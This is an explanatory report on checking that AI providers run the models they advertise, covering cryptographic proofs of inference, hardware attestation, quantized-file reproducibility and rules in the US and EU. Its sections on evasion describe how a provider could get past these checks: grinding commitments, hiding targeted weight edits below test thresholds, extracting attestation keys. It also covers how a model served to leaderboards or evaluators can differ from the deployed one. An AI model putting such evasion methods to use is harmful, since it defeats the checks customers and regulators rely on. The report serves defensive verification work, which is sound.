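The tilde means a weighted mixture of entries. Rows get the weights 1 − u and u, and columns get 1 − v and v. If u = 2 and v = 3, the rows of A combine into −1 × (1, 2) + 2 × (3, 4) = (5, 6). The columns of B combine into −2 × (5, 7) + 3 × (6, 8) = (8, 10). Mixing C both ways gives 100, and the equation holds:

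5 × 8 + 6 × 10 = 100

If the provider had claimed 51 instead of 50 in the last entry, C would have given 106.

The verifier can't calculate the left side of that sum, because B is secret. The sumcheck protocol solves this by having the provider send a polynomial that joins the two products:

g(t) = (5 + t)(8 + 2t) = 40 + 18t + 2t²

The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100, then picks a random t, say 4, and calculates g(4) = 144. The provider must then show that the mixtures of A and B at t = 4 are 9 and 16, whose product is 144. The commitment to the weights lets the provider prove the value for B without revealing the matrix. The value for A becomes a claim about the previous layer's output, and the proof continues backwards through the layers until it reaches the prompt.

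A provider who claimed 106 would need a different polynomial, and two different quadratics agree at most at two points. In zkLLM, t can take about 2²⁵⁴ values, so the chance of picking one of those points is negligible. A matrix 4,096 wide needs 12 rounds instead of one. The zero-knowledge version also masks the messages so they don't leak information about the weights.

Proving a large matrix product this way takes less work than calculating it, so the high cost of proofs must come mostly from elsewhere.

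### Why softmax is expensive

Sumcheck handles addition and multiplication, but models also use functions that are neither. Softmax, which decides how much attention each token pays to earlier ones, turns a row of scores z into positive shares that add up to 1:

softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

To prove an exponential, zkLLM uses a lookup, which shows that every input–output pair in the calculation appears in a public table of correct pairs. Let S be the values used, T the table, and mⱼ the number of times the calculation uses entry Tⱼ. All the values are in the table if:

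Σ 1/(X + Sᵢ) = Σ mⱼ/(X + Tⱼ)

The provider commits to S and m before the verifier picks a random X. If S = (2, 2, 5), T = (1, 2, 5) and X = 1, both sides equal 5/6. If S had a 3 instead of the 5, the left side would be 11/12, and no fixed counts could make the two sides agree for more than a few values of X.

In zkLLM, the softmax input can span 80 bits, and a lookup table with 2⁸⁰ entries would be impossible to store. zkLLM therefore splits each input into five 16-bit pieces and uses the fact that the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. In decimal digits, exp(−23) = exp(−20) × exp(−3), so two tables of ten entries can replace one of 100. zkLLM also avoids proving the division in softmax. The provider shifts each row of scores so that its exponentials add up to 1, and proves only that their sum is within a small tolerance of 1.

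Each lookup still takes much more work than computing the exponential, and attention needs a score for every pair of tokens in every attention head. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proofs about training, spent 56% to 64% of its proving time on softmax for four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. For each model, the matrix products outside attention took only 4 to 6 seconds in total.

### Costs in 2024 and 2026

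General-purpose systems were slower than zkLLM. *ZKTorch* (2025), which compiles many kinds of model into proofs, needed about 2,646 seconds per token for LLaMA-2-7B, according to Karvonen and colleagues. They also repeat an estimate that a 2,000-token answer would take zkLLM about 18 days to prove and 23 days to commit to. This estimate seems far too pessimistic, because the provider commits to a model only once and a single 803-second proof covers a pass over 2,048 tokens, which could include a finished answer.

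Two systems from late 2026 are much faster. Anthropic announced FlashProve in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), and Solberg presented a system from MoonMath.ai in *Sable* (2026).

| System | Model | Tokens | GPU | Proving time | Proof size | Hides weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | LLaMA-2-13B | 2,048 | A100 | 803 s | 188 kB | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400.7B) | 24 × 1,024 | H100 | 223 s | 18.8 MB per request | Yes |
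| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | No |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 | RTX PRO 6000 | 397.5 s | 345.7 MiB | No |

Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token. FlashProve and Sable's Qwen2.5 proofs are roughly 40 to 60 times faster than zkLLM per token and per parameter used, though newer GPUs account for part of the speedup.

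A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same model on Solberg's own engine, and about 90 times as long as running it on an ordinary 8-bit server. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, proving a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. Proving every chatbot reply is too slow and expensive, but proofs could be reasonable for an audit or an important decision.

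According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof checks only one token by default, the most likely next token after a window of text. An optional mode checks every token of a stored reply, but with a looser test. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and a reply that the provider cut short still passes. Sable checks every generated token, the sampling and the stopping rule. Sable is Solberg's own system and FlashProve is a rival, but anyone can check his claims about FlashProve in its public code.

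Sable's main weakness is that each proof reveals a little about the weights, and about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct the whole model. It therefore suits only open-weight models, for which an auditor could use replay instead. But someone without a large GPU, who couldn't use replay, can check a Sable proof on one CPU core in 19 seconds.

### Exact proofs of inexact arithmetic

These proofs work with whole numbers modulo a prime, while providers run models in floating-point arithmetic, whose results can depend on the batch and the GPU. zkLLM, FlashProve and Sable therefore replace the model with a whole-number version. An honest provider then has to serve that version, because the original might choose a different token and the provider couldn't prove the resulting answer.

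The whole-number version can differ noticeably from the 16-bit model. For Qwen2.5-32B, Sable's version chose the same most likely token as the 16-bit model at 86.3% of positions. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 8.3% higher than the 16-bit model's, while an ordinary 8-bit copy's was 0.7% higher. On two Qwen3 models, scores on MMLU and GSM8K stayed within 1.7 points of the 16-bit versions. FlashProve's version, which starts from a third party's 4-bit weights, chose a different token from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions on one set of text and 9.4% on another.

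Exact arithmetic doesn't have to reduce accuracy this much. zkLLM's version of LLaMA-2-13B had a perplexity of 6.528, compared with 6.520 for the original. But zkLLM works with numbers of about 254 bits, while Sable gets much of its speed from 31-bit numbers and 8-bit matrix inputs. Small numbers also create a security problem, because arithmetic modulo a prime wraps around (modulo 7, 5 + 4 equals 2). A cheating provider could exploit this to pass off a wrong result, so Sable has to prove that no intermediate value is large enough to wrap.

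An auditor who treats an undisclosed 8-bit copy as a substitute should do the same when a provider advertises Qwen2.5-32B and serves Sable's version. The provider has proved exactly what it ran, but it has changed the model, and customers need to know how much accuracy is lost.

### Proving random samples

Song proposes keeping the ordinary floating-point model and proving only some of its steps. The provider runs the model and commits to a record of the intermediate values. A hash of that commitment determines which steps to prove, so the provider can't choose them. For each selected step, the proof shows that the output follows from the recorded input to within a rounding tolerance. Errors don't build up, because each check starts from the provider's recorded values.

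If a share σ of the computation is wrong, the chance that k random samples all miss it is:

(1 − σ)^k

If the provider could commit only once, seven samples would catch a computation with half its steps wrong more than 99% of the time. But a dishonest provider can privately make new commitments until the hash selects only correct steps. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ such attempts and takes 105 samples from each of three pools. With σ = 0.5, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is then at most 2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹.

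This guarantee is much weaker than a full proof. At the default setting, a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every answer and still pass. Lowering the limit to 10% takes 691 samples per pool and 6.6 times as much proving work. Song argues that the default is enough for realistic cheating, because a smaller model makes practically every step wrong. That is persuasive for whole-answer substitution, but Song also describes a trick that could skip about 70% of the work of processing a prompt while making only about 4% of the computation count as wrong. He leaves it out of scope as exotic, and nobody has measured how much it would harm the answers.

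Proofs that use sampling also still take a lot of compute. A version with 153 samples took 450 seconds of GPU time for Qwen3-0.6B, a model about 50 times smaller than the one Sable proved in 92.5 seconds. The proof that this faster version hides the weights is also unfinished.

### Settling disputes after a challenge

Other designs produce no proof unless somebody objects. In refereed delegation, two or more parties run the same computation. If their results differ, a referee compares their intermediate results halfway through, then halfway through whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. For a computation with a billion steps, the referee needs about 30 comparisons to find the first step on which they disagree, and recalculates only that step.

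This approach adds little work when everyone is honest, but a wrong answer goes uncorrected if nobody reruns it. It requires at least one honest party that has the weights. It also requires arithmetic that gives identical results on every machine, which ordinary floating-point inference doesn't provide.

In proof-of-sampling schemes, verifiers who have put down a deposit rerun a random share of the answers. Suppose a provider also puts down a deposit, and loses it when caught. If substitution saves g per answer, verifiers check a share s of answers, and the provider loses D when caught, cheating doesn't pay as long as:

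s × D > g

If verifiers check 1% of answers and cheating saves one cent per answer, the penalty must exceed $1 to make cheating unprofitable. This gives the customer a reason to expect honesty, but no evidence about any particular answer. These verifiers also need the weights, so neither design helps a customer who suspects the developer of a closed model.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof ties an answer to a commitment, but not to the advertised model name. A provider could commit to an 8-billion-parameter model, call it a 70-billion-parameter one, and produce valid proofs indefinitely. For an open-weight model, anyone can recompute Sable's commitment from the published weights. Solberg warns that the customer must never take the commitment, or the lookup tables and other constants, from the server being checked. For a closed model, someone the customer trusts has to link the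 commitment to the model's name. Hardware attestation has the same problem.

The proof also covers only the text specified in it. If a provider adds a hidden system prompt, a Sable proof for the visible prompt fails, so the provider has to reveal the full text to the customer. Song's design instead lets the provider commit to a hidden prompt, which shows that the prompt hasn't changed without revealing its contents.

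A provider that proves only some answers could run the claimed model for those and a substitute for the rest. To prevent this, customers should pick answers at random after receiving them and ask for proofs of those. If they check 1% of the answers and the provider substitutes 10%, the chance of selecting at least one substituted answer is 63% after 1,000 answers and over 99% after 5,000. At Sable's overhead, checking 1% would raise the provider's computing bill by roughly half. The provider should also sign each answer when sending it, or it could later deny having sent the ones it can't prove.

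A dishonest provider can still refuse to prove a selected answer and blame a technical fault. It could claim, for example, that a value went outside the range the whole-number model allows. Solberg found no such case in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text or in 160 sequences designed to cause problems. If the model is open-weight, the customer can check the claim by running the whole-number model. If it is closed, the customer can only count the refusals, and more than a rare refusal would be good reason for suspicion.

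## Hardware attestation of the running model

Hardware attestation requires far less computation than a cryptographic proof because the provider runs the model almost as usual. The customer checks the machine's signed statement about its software before sending a request, but has to trust the chip makers and anyone with physical access to the machine.

The statement comes from a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the computer, including the operator's own software. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP can isolate a whole virtual machine, and Nvidia's confidential computing mode extends the isolation to GPUs. The provider can still start and stop the virtual machine but can't read or alter its memory.

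### One attested request

The AI company Cohere uses TEEs for a hosting service called Model Vault Encrypted. The steps below mostly follow Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, which describes the process on AMD processors. Step 2 comes from Tinfoil, a company that sells attested inference.

1. As the machine starts, the hardware calculates hashes of the firmware, the operating system and the inference software. A hash is a short value that changes if any part of the data changes. Without these hashes, a genuine chip could be running altered software that forwards requests to another model.
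2. The measured software checks the weights against a hash that it already holds. If it doesn't, the customer knows which program is running but not which model the program has loaded.
3. The machine creates a pair of encryption keys, keeps the private one in protected memory and puts the public one in its report. Otherwise the provider could get a report from an honest machine and answer the customer from a different one.
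4. The customer's software sends a new random number as a challenge, and the machine includes it in the report. Without the challenge, the provider could replay a report that it saved before switching models.
5. The CPU and the GPU sign their evidence with keys built into the chips. If the CPU didn't sign, anyone could write a report. If the GPU didn't, it might be running outside its protected mode, where the provider could interfere with the model.
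6. The customer's software checks the signatures against the chip makers' certificates and compares the hashes with published values. A customer who checks only the signatures could accept a perfectly genuine report about the wrong model.
7. The customer's software encrypts the request with the public key from the report. Only a machine that holds the private key can read it.

The attestation report describes the machine but not individual answers. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) adds a signed statement for each answer that ties the output to the weights, system prompt and input. A customer could keep these statements as receipts and use them to check whether the provider had changed a fixed system prompt.

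### How the weights get into the report

The hardware measures what the machine loads at launch, but inference software usually reads the weights from disk afterwards. A basic attestation report could therefore be identical for a 70-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter one.

One solution is for the measured software to hash the weights and add the hash to the report. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes this for closed weights on an open-source server. The customer can read the server's code, so they can trust the hash it reports without seeing the weights.

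Tinfoil instead checks the weights every time the machine reads them from disk. Its Modelwrap tool splits the files into 4-kilobyte blocks and hashes each block, then repeatedly hashes groups of hashes until a single 32-byte root hash remains (Tinfoil, 2026). The root hash is part of the start-up configuration that the CPU measures. When the inference engine reads a block, the operating system recalculates the hashes from that block up to the root, and returns an error if the result doesn't match the measured root hash. The machine can therefore load only the weights named in its report, even though the CPU made its measurements before the engine loaded anything.

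Checking every read prevents the operator from passing one check and then swapping the files on disk. The hashes add about 0.8% to storage. Loading a model from a fast disk takes about 80% longer, but the check does not slow the model once the weights are in GPU memory.

Some inference engines can quantize a model as they load it, so the correct weights may still run at the wrong precision. The attestation report therefore has to cover the engine's settings as well as the model files.

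### The effect on speed

Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on one H100 GPU with and without a TEE. The TEE reduced throughput by 15.38% with one request at a time and by 2.88% with 64 at once. The first token took 9% longer to arrive with one request and 16% longer with 64.

More recent measurements explain why a busy server loses less throughput. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that the GPU's own calculations are hardly any slower. The delay comes from encrypted communication, which adds about 12 microseconds to each command that the CPU sends to the GPU. One of their tests needed about 185 commands for every step in which the model generates tokens:

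185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

That made a step of 4.5 milliseconds about 50% longer. With more requests in a batch, each step takes longer but the added time stays about the same, so the percentage falls. The results from Cai and colleagues fit this explanation. Their TEE added about 1.6 milliseconds per token for one request and about 2 milliseconds per step for 64 requests, if the server handled all 64 in a single batch.

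Large models also need several GPUs, and encrypting the traffic between them adds a second cost. Asad and Grunseid measured these losses on Nvidia's B200 GPUs:

| Model and set-up | Throughput lost |
|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), 4 GPUs | about 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 8 GPUs | about 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, 8 GPUs, inputs of 4,000 tokens | 11.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, 8 GPUs, inputs of 32,000 tokens | 1.9% |
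| Qwen3-8B, 1 GPU, unmodified software | 34% to 39% |

The last row shows how much the loss depends on the software. Inference engines normally copy data between the CPU and GPU while the GPU is working, and confidential mode prevents this unless somebody adapts the engine. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports losses of 13% to 27% on the newer B300 with default software. Changing one setting recovered 57% of the loss in one test. The paper also found that faster GPUs lose proportionally more, because the encrypted connection doesn't speed up with them. The same software lost about 10% on a slower GPU and about 26% on the B300.

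Both pairs of researchers work for confidential computing companies, Confidential.ai and Phala, so they have an interest in reporting small losses. But both also published their poor results, and even the worst of these losses is far smaller than the overhead of Solberg's cryptographic proofs. At a loss of 3%, a provider could reasonably attest every request.

### Services that offer attested inference

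Tinfoil attests the weights. Tinfoil's *Backend infrastructure* explains that each release has a public configuration file containing the root hash of the model. Tinfoil records the expected measurements in a public log that nobody can edit afterwards, and the customer's software compares them with the machine's report before sending any data.

This automatic check shows only that the machine is running what Tinfoil published. To confirm that Tinfoil published the right model, somebody still has to run Modelwrap on the developer's files and compare the root hashes. The tool is open source, so one careful person could do this for every customer.

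Cohere is less clear about whether its service measures the weights. The service is in beta and runs open models from Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Alibaba and Mistral on H100 GPUs. Cohere lists the measured items as the firmware, kernel, inference workload and container policy, plus the GPU's firmware and driver, but doesn't mention weight files. However, Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* states that any change to the model changes the measurements. Both could be true if the measured workload includes the weights. A customer who wants to rule out substitution should ask Cohere which measured value covers the weight files and how to recalculate it.

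Edgeless Systems says that attestation in its Privatemode service lets the client verify exactly which model, runtime and configuration are processing a request. Elsewhere the company describes certificates for all the software running inside the service, but it is unclear whether these cover the model weights.

These companies mainly advertise privacy. A customer who only wants to keep prompts secret needs to know that the software won't leak them and may not care which weights it loads. An "attested" label is therefore weak evidence of which model is running unless the provider says how it handles the weights.

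### Linking a hash to a model's name

Somebody has to link the hash to the model's name, as with the commitment in a cryptographic proof. For an open-weight model, anyone can download the developer's files and recalculate the hash. The customer should specify the exact release, because developers sometimes update files under the same name.

A developer can also sign the hashes of its files, which saves customers from downloading hundreds of gigabytes. This could work for closed models too. If OpenAI signed the hash of a GPT model, a customer could verify, without seeing the weights, that a cloud company was running that model. The signature wouldn't help a customer who suspects OpenAI itself of substituting a smaller model, since OpenAI could sign that model's hash too.

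When there is no signature, Cai and colleagues suggest treating a closed model's name as an alias for one particular hash. An unchanged hash means the weights haven't changed, but a substitute could have been there from the first day, as with other kinds of monitoring.

An external, public, append-only log makes such promises harder to break. A developer that has to enter each name and hash in the log can't give different customers different hashes for the same name without leaving a record. This works only if customers, or someone acting for them, read the log. Tinfoil's log also records changes Tinfoil makes to its own releases.

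### Why quantized copies are hard to verify

A developer usually signs the full-precision weights, but many providers run a quantized copy, which has a different hash. The customer therefore needs evidence that the copy is a faithful quantization of the signed original. The obvious check is to repeat the quantization and see whether the files match.

*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) tested whether independent verification is possible for quantized models in GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers. Of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, 198 contained weight files. The original weights and any calibration data were available for 148 of these, but none of the 198 recorded the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings used to produce the quantized file. None therefore met the paper's standard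 for independent verification, which requires a record of every input.

These details matter because of rounding. Some processors can multiply two numbers and add a third in one operation, rounding only once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. With three significant digits, the two methods give:

Rounding twice: 1.23 × 4.56 ≈ 5.61, and 5.61 − 5.60 = 0.01

Rounding once: 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 = 0.0088

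Quantization software tries many scales for each small block of weights and keeps the one with the smallest error. When two scales are almost equally good, a tiny rounding difference can change which one it keeps, and therefore the stored weights.

Liu and Tsai quantized the same model on an Apple computer and a Linux machine with an x86 processor, using the default version of llama.cpp, the standard software for GGUF. The results differed between the two machines for three of the four formats they tried. A compiler setting that turns off the combined operation made all four identical, with no measurable effect on quality. Even so, llama.cpp doesn't use this setting by default, and a proposal to make the output consistent was still open in September 2026.

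Even with the same arithmetic, a quantized file's label doesn't contain enough information to rebuild it. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight published files from four repositories using only the publisher's description, and one matched. "Q4_K_M", for example, refers to a 4-bit format, but the publisher had kept some parts of the model at higher precision without mentioning it in the description. With those choices and the right compiler setting, seven of the eight files matched on an x86 processor and five on an Arm processor.

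The calibration data caused another problem. Publishers often run the model on sample text to find which weights matter most, then quantize those more carefully. Liu and Tsai repeated this step for one model using the same text, and their values typically differed from the published ones by about 0.005%. Using their values instead of the publisher's changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors, the blocks of numbers that make up its weights. A verifier therefore needs the publisher's exact file of calibration values.

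#### Why a near match isn't enough

A verifier who accepts a file that is almost the same as the rebuilt one leaves room for tampering. In one comparison without tampering, a difference in arithmetic changed only 0.22% of the weights, and most of those changes were tiny. But in a model with 1.1 billion quantized weights, Liu and Tsai could hide about two million small random edits within the variation that their test had to allow.

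Targeted edits are more worrying. Changing only the weights that represent one word, with every edit below the test's threshold, made a model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". Only an exact comparison would reliably detect such edits.

The publisher of a quantized copy could sign it, but the signature would prove only who made the copy. A dishonest publisher can validly sign a tampered file.

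The provider of an attested service can prove exactly which 4-bit file it runs, but the customer still can't show that the file came from the developer's model. If someone rebuilds the file from that model and the two files don't match, this is only weak evidence of substitution, because the same model converted on a different computer could also produce a file that doesn't match.

The simplest remedy is for developers to publish and sign their own quantized versions. Qwen already publishes FP8 copies. Another is to run the quantization inside a TEE, which could sign a statement that it read one set of weights and produced another. Liu and Tsai prefer exact rebuilding and would use attestation where rebuilding isn't possible. They studied only files made with llama.cpp on CPUs. Some other formats come from software that runs on GPUs, and might be even harder to reproduce.

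### Attacks on the hardware

Researchers have repeatedly broken the isolation that TEEs are supposed to provide. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which the attacker places a device between a computer's memory and its motherboard. Both can extract secrets from a TEE by exploiting the processor's memory encryption, which always produces the same ciphertext for the same data at the same address.

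These attacks are especially relevant to model substitution because the suspect is the provider, which may own the machine and can open it at any time. In most discussions of TEEs, the attacker is a stranger or a dishonest employee who wants to read a customer's data. A provider that extracted the attestation signing key could sign a report for any model it wanted to claim. One compromised machine might be enough to produce false reports for many others.

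Chip makers largely don't design against physical attacks. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), Nvidia's threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks, and Cohere's *Security Model* lists attacks that need deep physical access as a remaining risk. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) argues that threat models should include physical access. *TEE Anchor* points out that fixing the predictable encryption requires changing the processor itself, so a software update won't repair machines already in use.

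Attestation is more persuasive when the provider rents its machines from a large cloud company, which guards its data centres closely and gains little from helping the provider cheat. But the customer has to know that the machine that signed the report is in such a data centre, and an ordinary report may not establish that. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to do so. If the provider runs attested machines in its own building, attestation is much weaker evidence against a determined cheat, although it still makes cheating harder than editing a model's name in a response.

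Other attacks need only software. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* lists security flaws that researchers have found in AMD's and Intel's environments, as well as side-channel attacks on Nvidia GPUs, which infer secrets from signs such as memory-access patterns or electromagnetic signals. Flaws that expose signing keys or let the host interfere with a running program are more relevant to substitution than those that leak a customer's prompt, because leaking a prompt doesn't let the provider change the model. Chip makers can fix some of these flaws with new firmware. Attestation reports include the firmware's security version, so the customer's software can refuse machines without the update.

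### Trust in the chip makers

Attestation replaces trust in the provider with trust in several other companies. Cohere's list of trusted components includes the CPU and GPU hardware, their firmware and Intel's attestation service. Some of the firmware is closed source, so customers can verify its version but can't inspect what it does.

Most customers are still better off trusting the chip makers than the provider. Intel, AMD and Nvidia earn nothing when a provider swaps a large model for a small one, and a chip maker caught signing false reports would damage a much larger business. Customers can also reduce the number of companies they have to trust. On AMD machines, Cohere's software checks the CPU's evidence on the customer's own computer and relies on an outside service only for the GPU.

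The inference software also needs scrutiny, because a hash only shows which program the machine is running. A secret program could send every tenth request elsewhere, and the attestation report would still look normal. Cohere and Tinfoil publish their code and let others rebuild the software and reproduce the hashes.

Yin and Wang found a further gap in systems with several B300 GPUs. The software that sets up the connections between the GPUs runs on the provider's side, outside the TEE. Customers can verify the GPUs and see whether the connections are working, but they can't verify the setup software or its settings. This affects the largest models most, since they don't fit on one GPU.

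### Requests sent outside the attested machines

A provider could attest one machine and send most of its traffic to cheaper, unattested ones. The customer's software can prevent this by encrypting each request with the key in the attestation report. Cohere explains that a load balancer can forward the encrypted request to any machine, but a machine that hasn't passed attestation can't decrypt it.

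Customers who don't use the checking software get no such protection. Cohere's app displays a verification badge, but the company's *Verifying Your Deployment* calls it informational and says the customer-side check is what protects the data. A badge on a provider's website is no better evidence of which model is running than the model name in a response.

An attested machine could also decrypt the request and forward it to an unattested one. The customer has to rule this out by reading the published code or relying on someone who has. Requests to Tinfoil go first to an attested router, which checks each model's machine in the same way before forwarding anything to it. The list that links each model to its public repository is part of the router's measured code, so Tinfoil can't change the list unnoticed.

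However, the router accepts the latest release in that repository. Tinfoil could therefore publish a release with different weights under the same model name, and the router would start using it. The change would appear in the public log, but a customer who doesn't check the log could miss it.

A reseller or gateway that decrypts a request can send it to any model, regardless of what the upstream provider has attested. Tinfoil offers an encryption method that lets an intermediary handle billing and passwords without reading the request or the answer. This would protect a reseller's customers only if their own software encrypted the request and checked the attested key.

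### Why providers may be reluctant

Cai and colleagues consider adoption by providers the main barrier. A provider needs recent GPUs and CPUs that support TEEs, and engineers who can adapt the inference engine. It also has to publish its inference software, or at least let an independent party inspect it, which is a sacrifice for a company whose main advantage is a faster engine.

The need to keep weights secret is a weaker objection, because attestation can protect them. Nvidia has published a design in which a developer delivers an encrypted model to someone else's computers and keeps control of the weights. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes how the developer verifies a machine before releasing the key that decrypts the weights, and the user verifies the same machine before sending any data. Developers of closed models have their own reasons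 to want such systems. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sets out design principles for them and discusses how to keep the model confidential during inference.

A provider that profits from substitution has good reason to refuse attestation, but an honest provider might also refuse because of the cost or because it lacks the hardware. A refusal alone is therefore weak evidence of cheating. It is more suspicious if competitors offer attested access to the same model at a similar price.

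## Showing that the tested model is the deployed one

Attestation can show which weights a machine is running. A benchmark score or safety test applies to a service only if the evaluator tested the same weights that the service runs, at the same precision and with the same system prompt, safeguards and routing.

The effect of routing is the easiest to calculate. Suppose the tested model complies with a share a of harmful requests, and a second model complies with a share b. If the provider sends a random share ρ of requests to the second model, the service complies with:

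(1 − ρ)a + ρb

With a = 1%, b = 20% and ρ = 10%, the result is 2.9%, almost three times the rate in the evaluator's report. The rate could be much higher if the routing isn't random. If the provider's router sent every harmful request to the second model, the rate would be 20%, and testing the first model would not have revealed the problem at all.

Sometimes the tested system deliberately differs from the deployed one. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for national security risks, and developers often supply it with versions that have reduced or no safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Removing safeguards makes sense when measuring dangerous capabilities, because a filter could hide what the model can do. If the unprotected version can't help with an attack, the same weights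 behind a filter presumably can't either.

But that reasoning holds only if the deployed model has the same weights and no extra tools that make it more capable. The test also provides no evidence of how well the public version's safeguards work. To make a claim about those safeguards, an evaluator has to test them as customers encounter them.

### Llama 4 Maverick on a public leaderboard

On April 5, 2025, Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a leaderboard since renamed Arena. Visitors to the site compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A model that scores 100 points higher than another should win about 64% of the votes between them. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) attributes the score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version", which was not the one people could download.

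LMArena responded within days, saying that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to optimise for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). It also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons (The Decoder, 2025). When LMArena scored the public version, that model ranked below several older ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AINews.

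Unlike in ordinary substitution, people who downloaded Maverick got the weights Meta offered, but the advertised score belonged to another model. Meta partly disclosed the difference by mentioning the experimental version in its announcement and putting "Experimental" in the model's name on the leaderboard. heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the leaderboard did not specifically forbid customised versions. However, LMSYS (2024), the group behind the leaderboard, had published a policy a year earlier that limited the rankings to models third parties could use. If that policy still applied, a version available only on the leaderboard shouldn't have had a public score.

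Outsiders found the mismatch quickly because Maverick's weights were public. Interconnects' *Llama 4* reports that many people noticed the model behaving very differently on LMArena than at other providers. If the model had been closed, outsiders could have compared the leaderboard's answers only with those from the developer's own service.

According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a developer that wants a score to appear at launch must now confirm in writing that the pre-release model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can evaluate the public version. Even without a known difference, the score stays preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release.

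The new votes seem a better safeguard than the written confirmation because they measure the public model. The results can still be misleading if the developer recognises Arena's requests and treats them differently. Developers can still test several variants anonymously before choosing one to release.

### What governments require

Governments have no equally direct rule for the leading AI models:

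| Rule | Must the developer show that the tested and deployed models match? | What triggers new tests or reports |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No explicit duty, but the Commission can demand access | Developers must keep documentation up to date |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Must describe the versions on the market | Material changes, plus regular updates for the most capable models |
| California's frontier-model law | No explicit duty, but false statements about serious risks are illegal | A new or substantially modified model |
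| CAISI testing agreements (voluntary) | None announced | None announced |
| White House accord (voluntary) | None announced | None announced |

The EU AI Act's strictest requirements for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate such a model, including with adversarial tests. Article 92 allows the European Commission to run its own evaluation and to demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The Commission could use this power to compare the tested and deployed models, but the Act doesn't require it to.

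The code of practice, published in July 2025, is more specific. Developers that sign it agree to tell the EU's AI Office which versions they offer and how the risks and safeguards of those versions differ. They also agree to update their risk assessment if further training, new tools or more computation per answer materially changes what a model can do. If the change is deliberate, they have to finish the update before releasing the changed model. Secretly switching customers to a smaller or quantized model that nobody had tested under the advertised name might not count as such a change, because the code focuses on severe risks and a weaker model will often pose less of one.

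The Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, are clearer about when a changed system must be reassessed. A "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment.

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report. A developer that reported tests of one model and deployed another could be making a false or misleading statement about that risk, for which the state can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York has passed a similar law. In June 2026 the law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft in Congress that would temporarily override some state AI laws, so these duties may not last.

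Federal testing is voluntary. CAISI's agreements cover models before and after deployment, and by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations. An executive order of June 2 explicitly rules out mandatory licensing (Ropes & Gray, 2026), but it adds a way for developers to give the government access up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. In a month, a developer could retrain or quantize a model that the government has already tested.

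It is unknown whether the detailed testing framework addresses this. The White House finalised it in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that even the list of models it covers was unclear.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed on September 29, 2026 to the White House accord, which brings in outside auditors. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: controls during training and deployment, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor and a board committee. The companies are to hire the auditors by December 31, 2026 and have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's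 *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

Under a voluntary safety pact, auditors hired by AI companies will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). They would probably need to examine the deployed system to do that, which would give them a good reason to check that it matches the tested one. But the pact creates no legal duty, though President Trump called it morally binding. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline. The companies could easily make the pact more useful by requiring auditors, in their contracts, to compare the tested and deployed models.

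### What a regulator could check

A regulator with legal powers can demand things that no customer can get, including the weights of a closed model. It could combine several of the methods already described:

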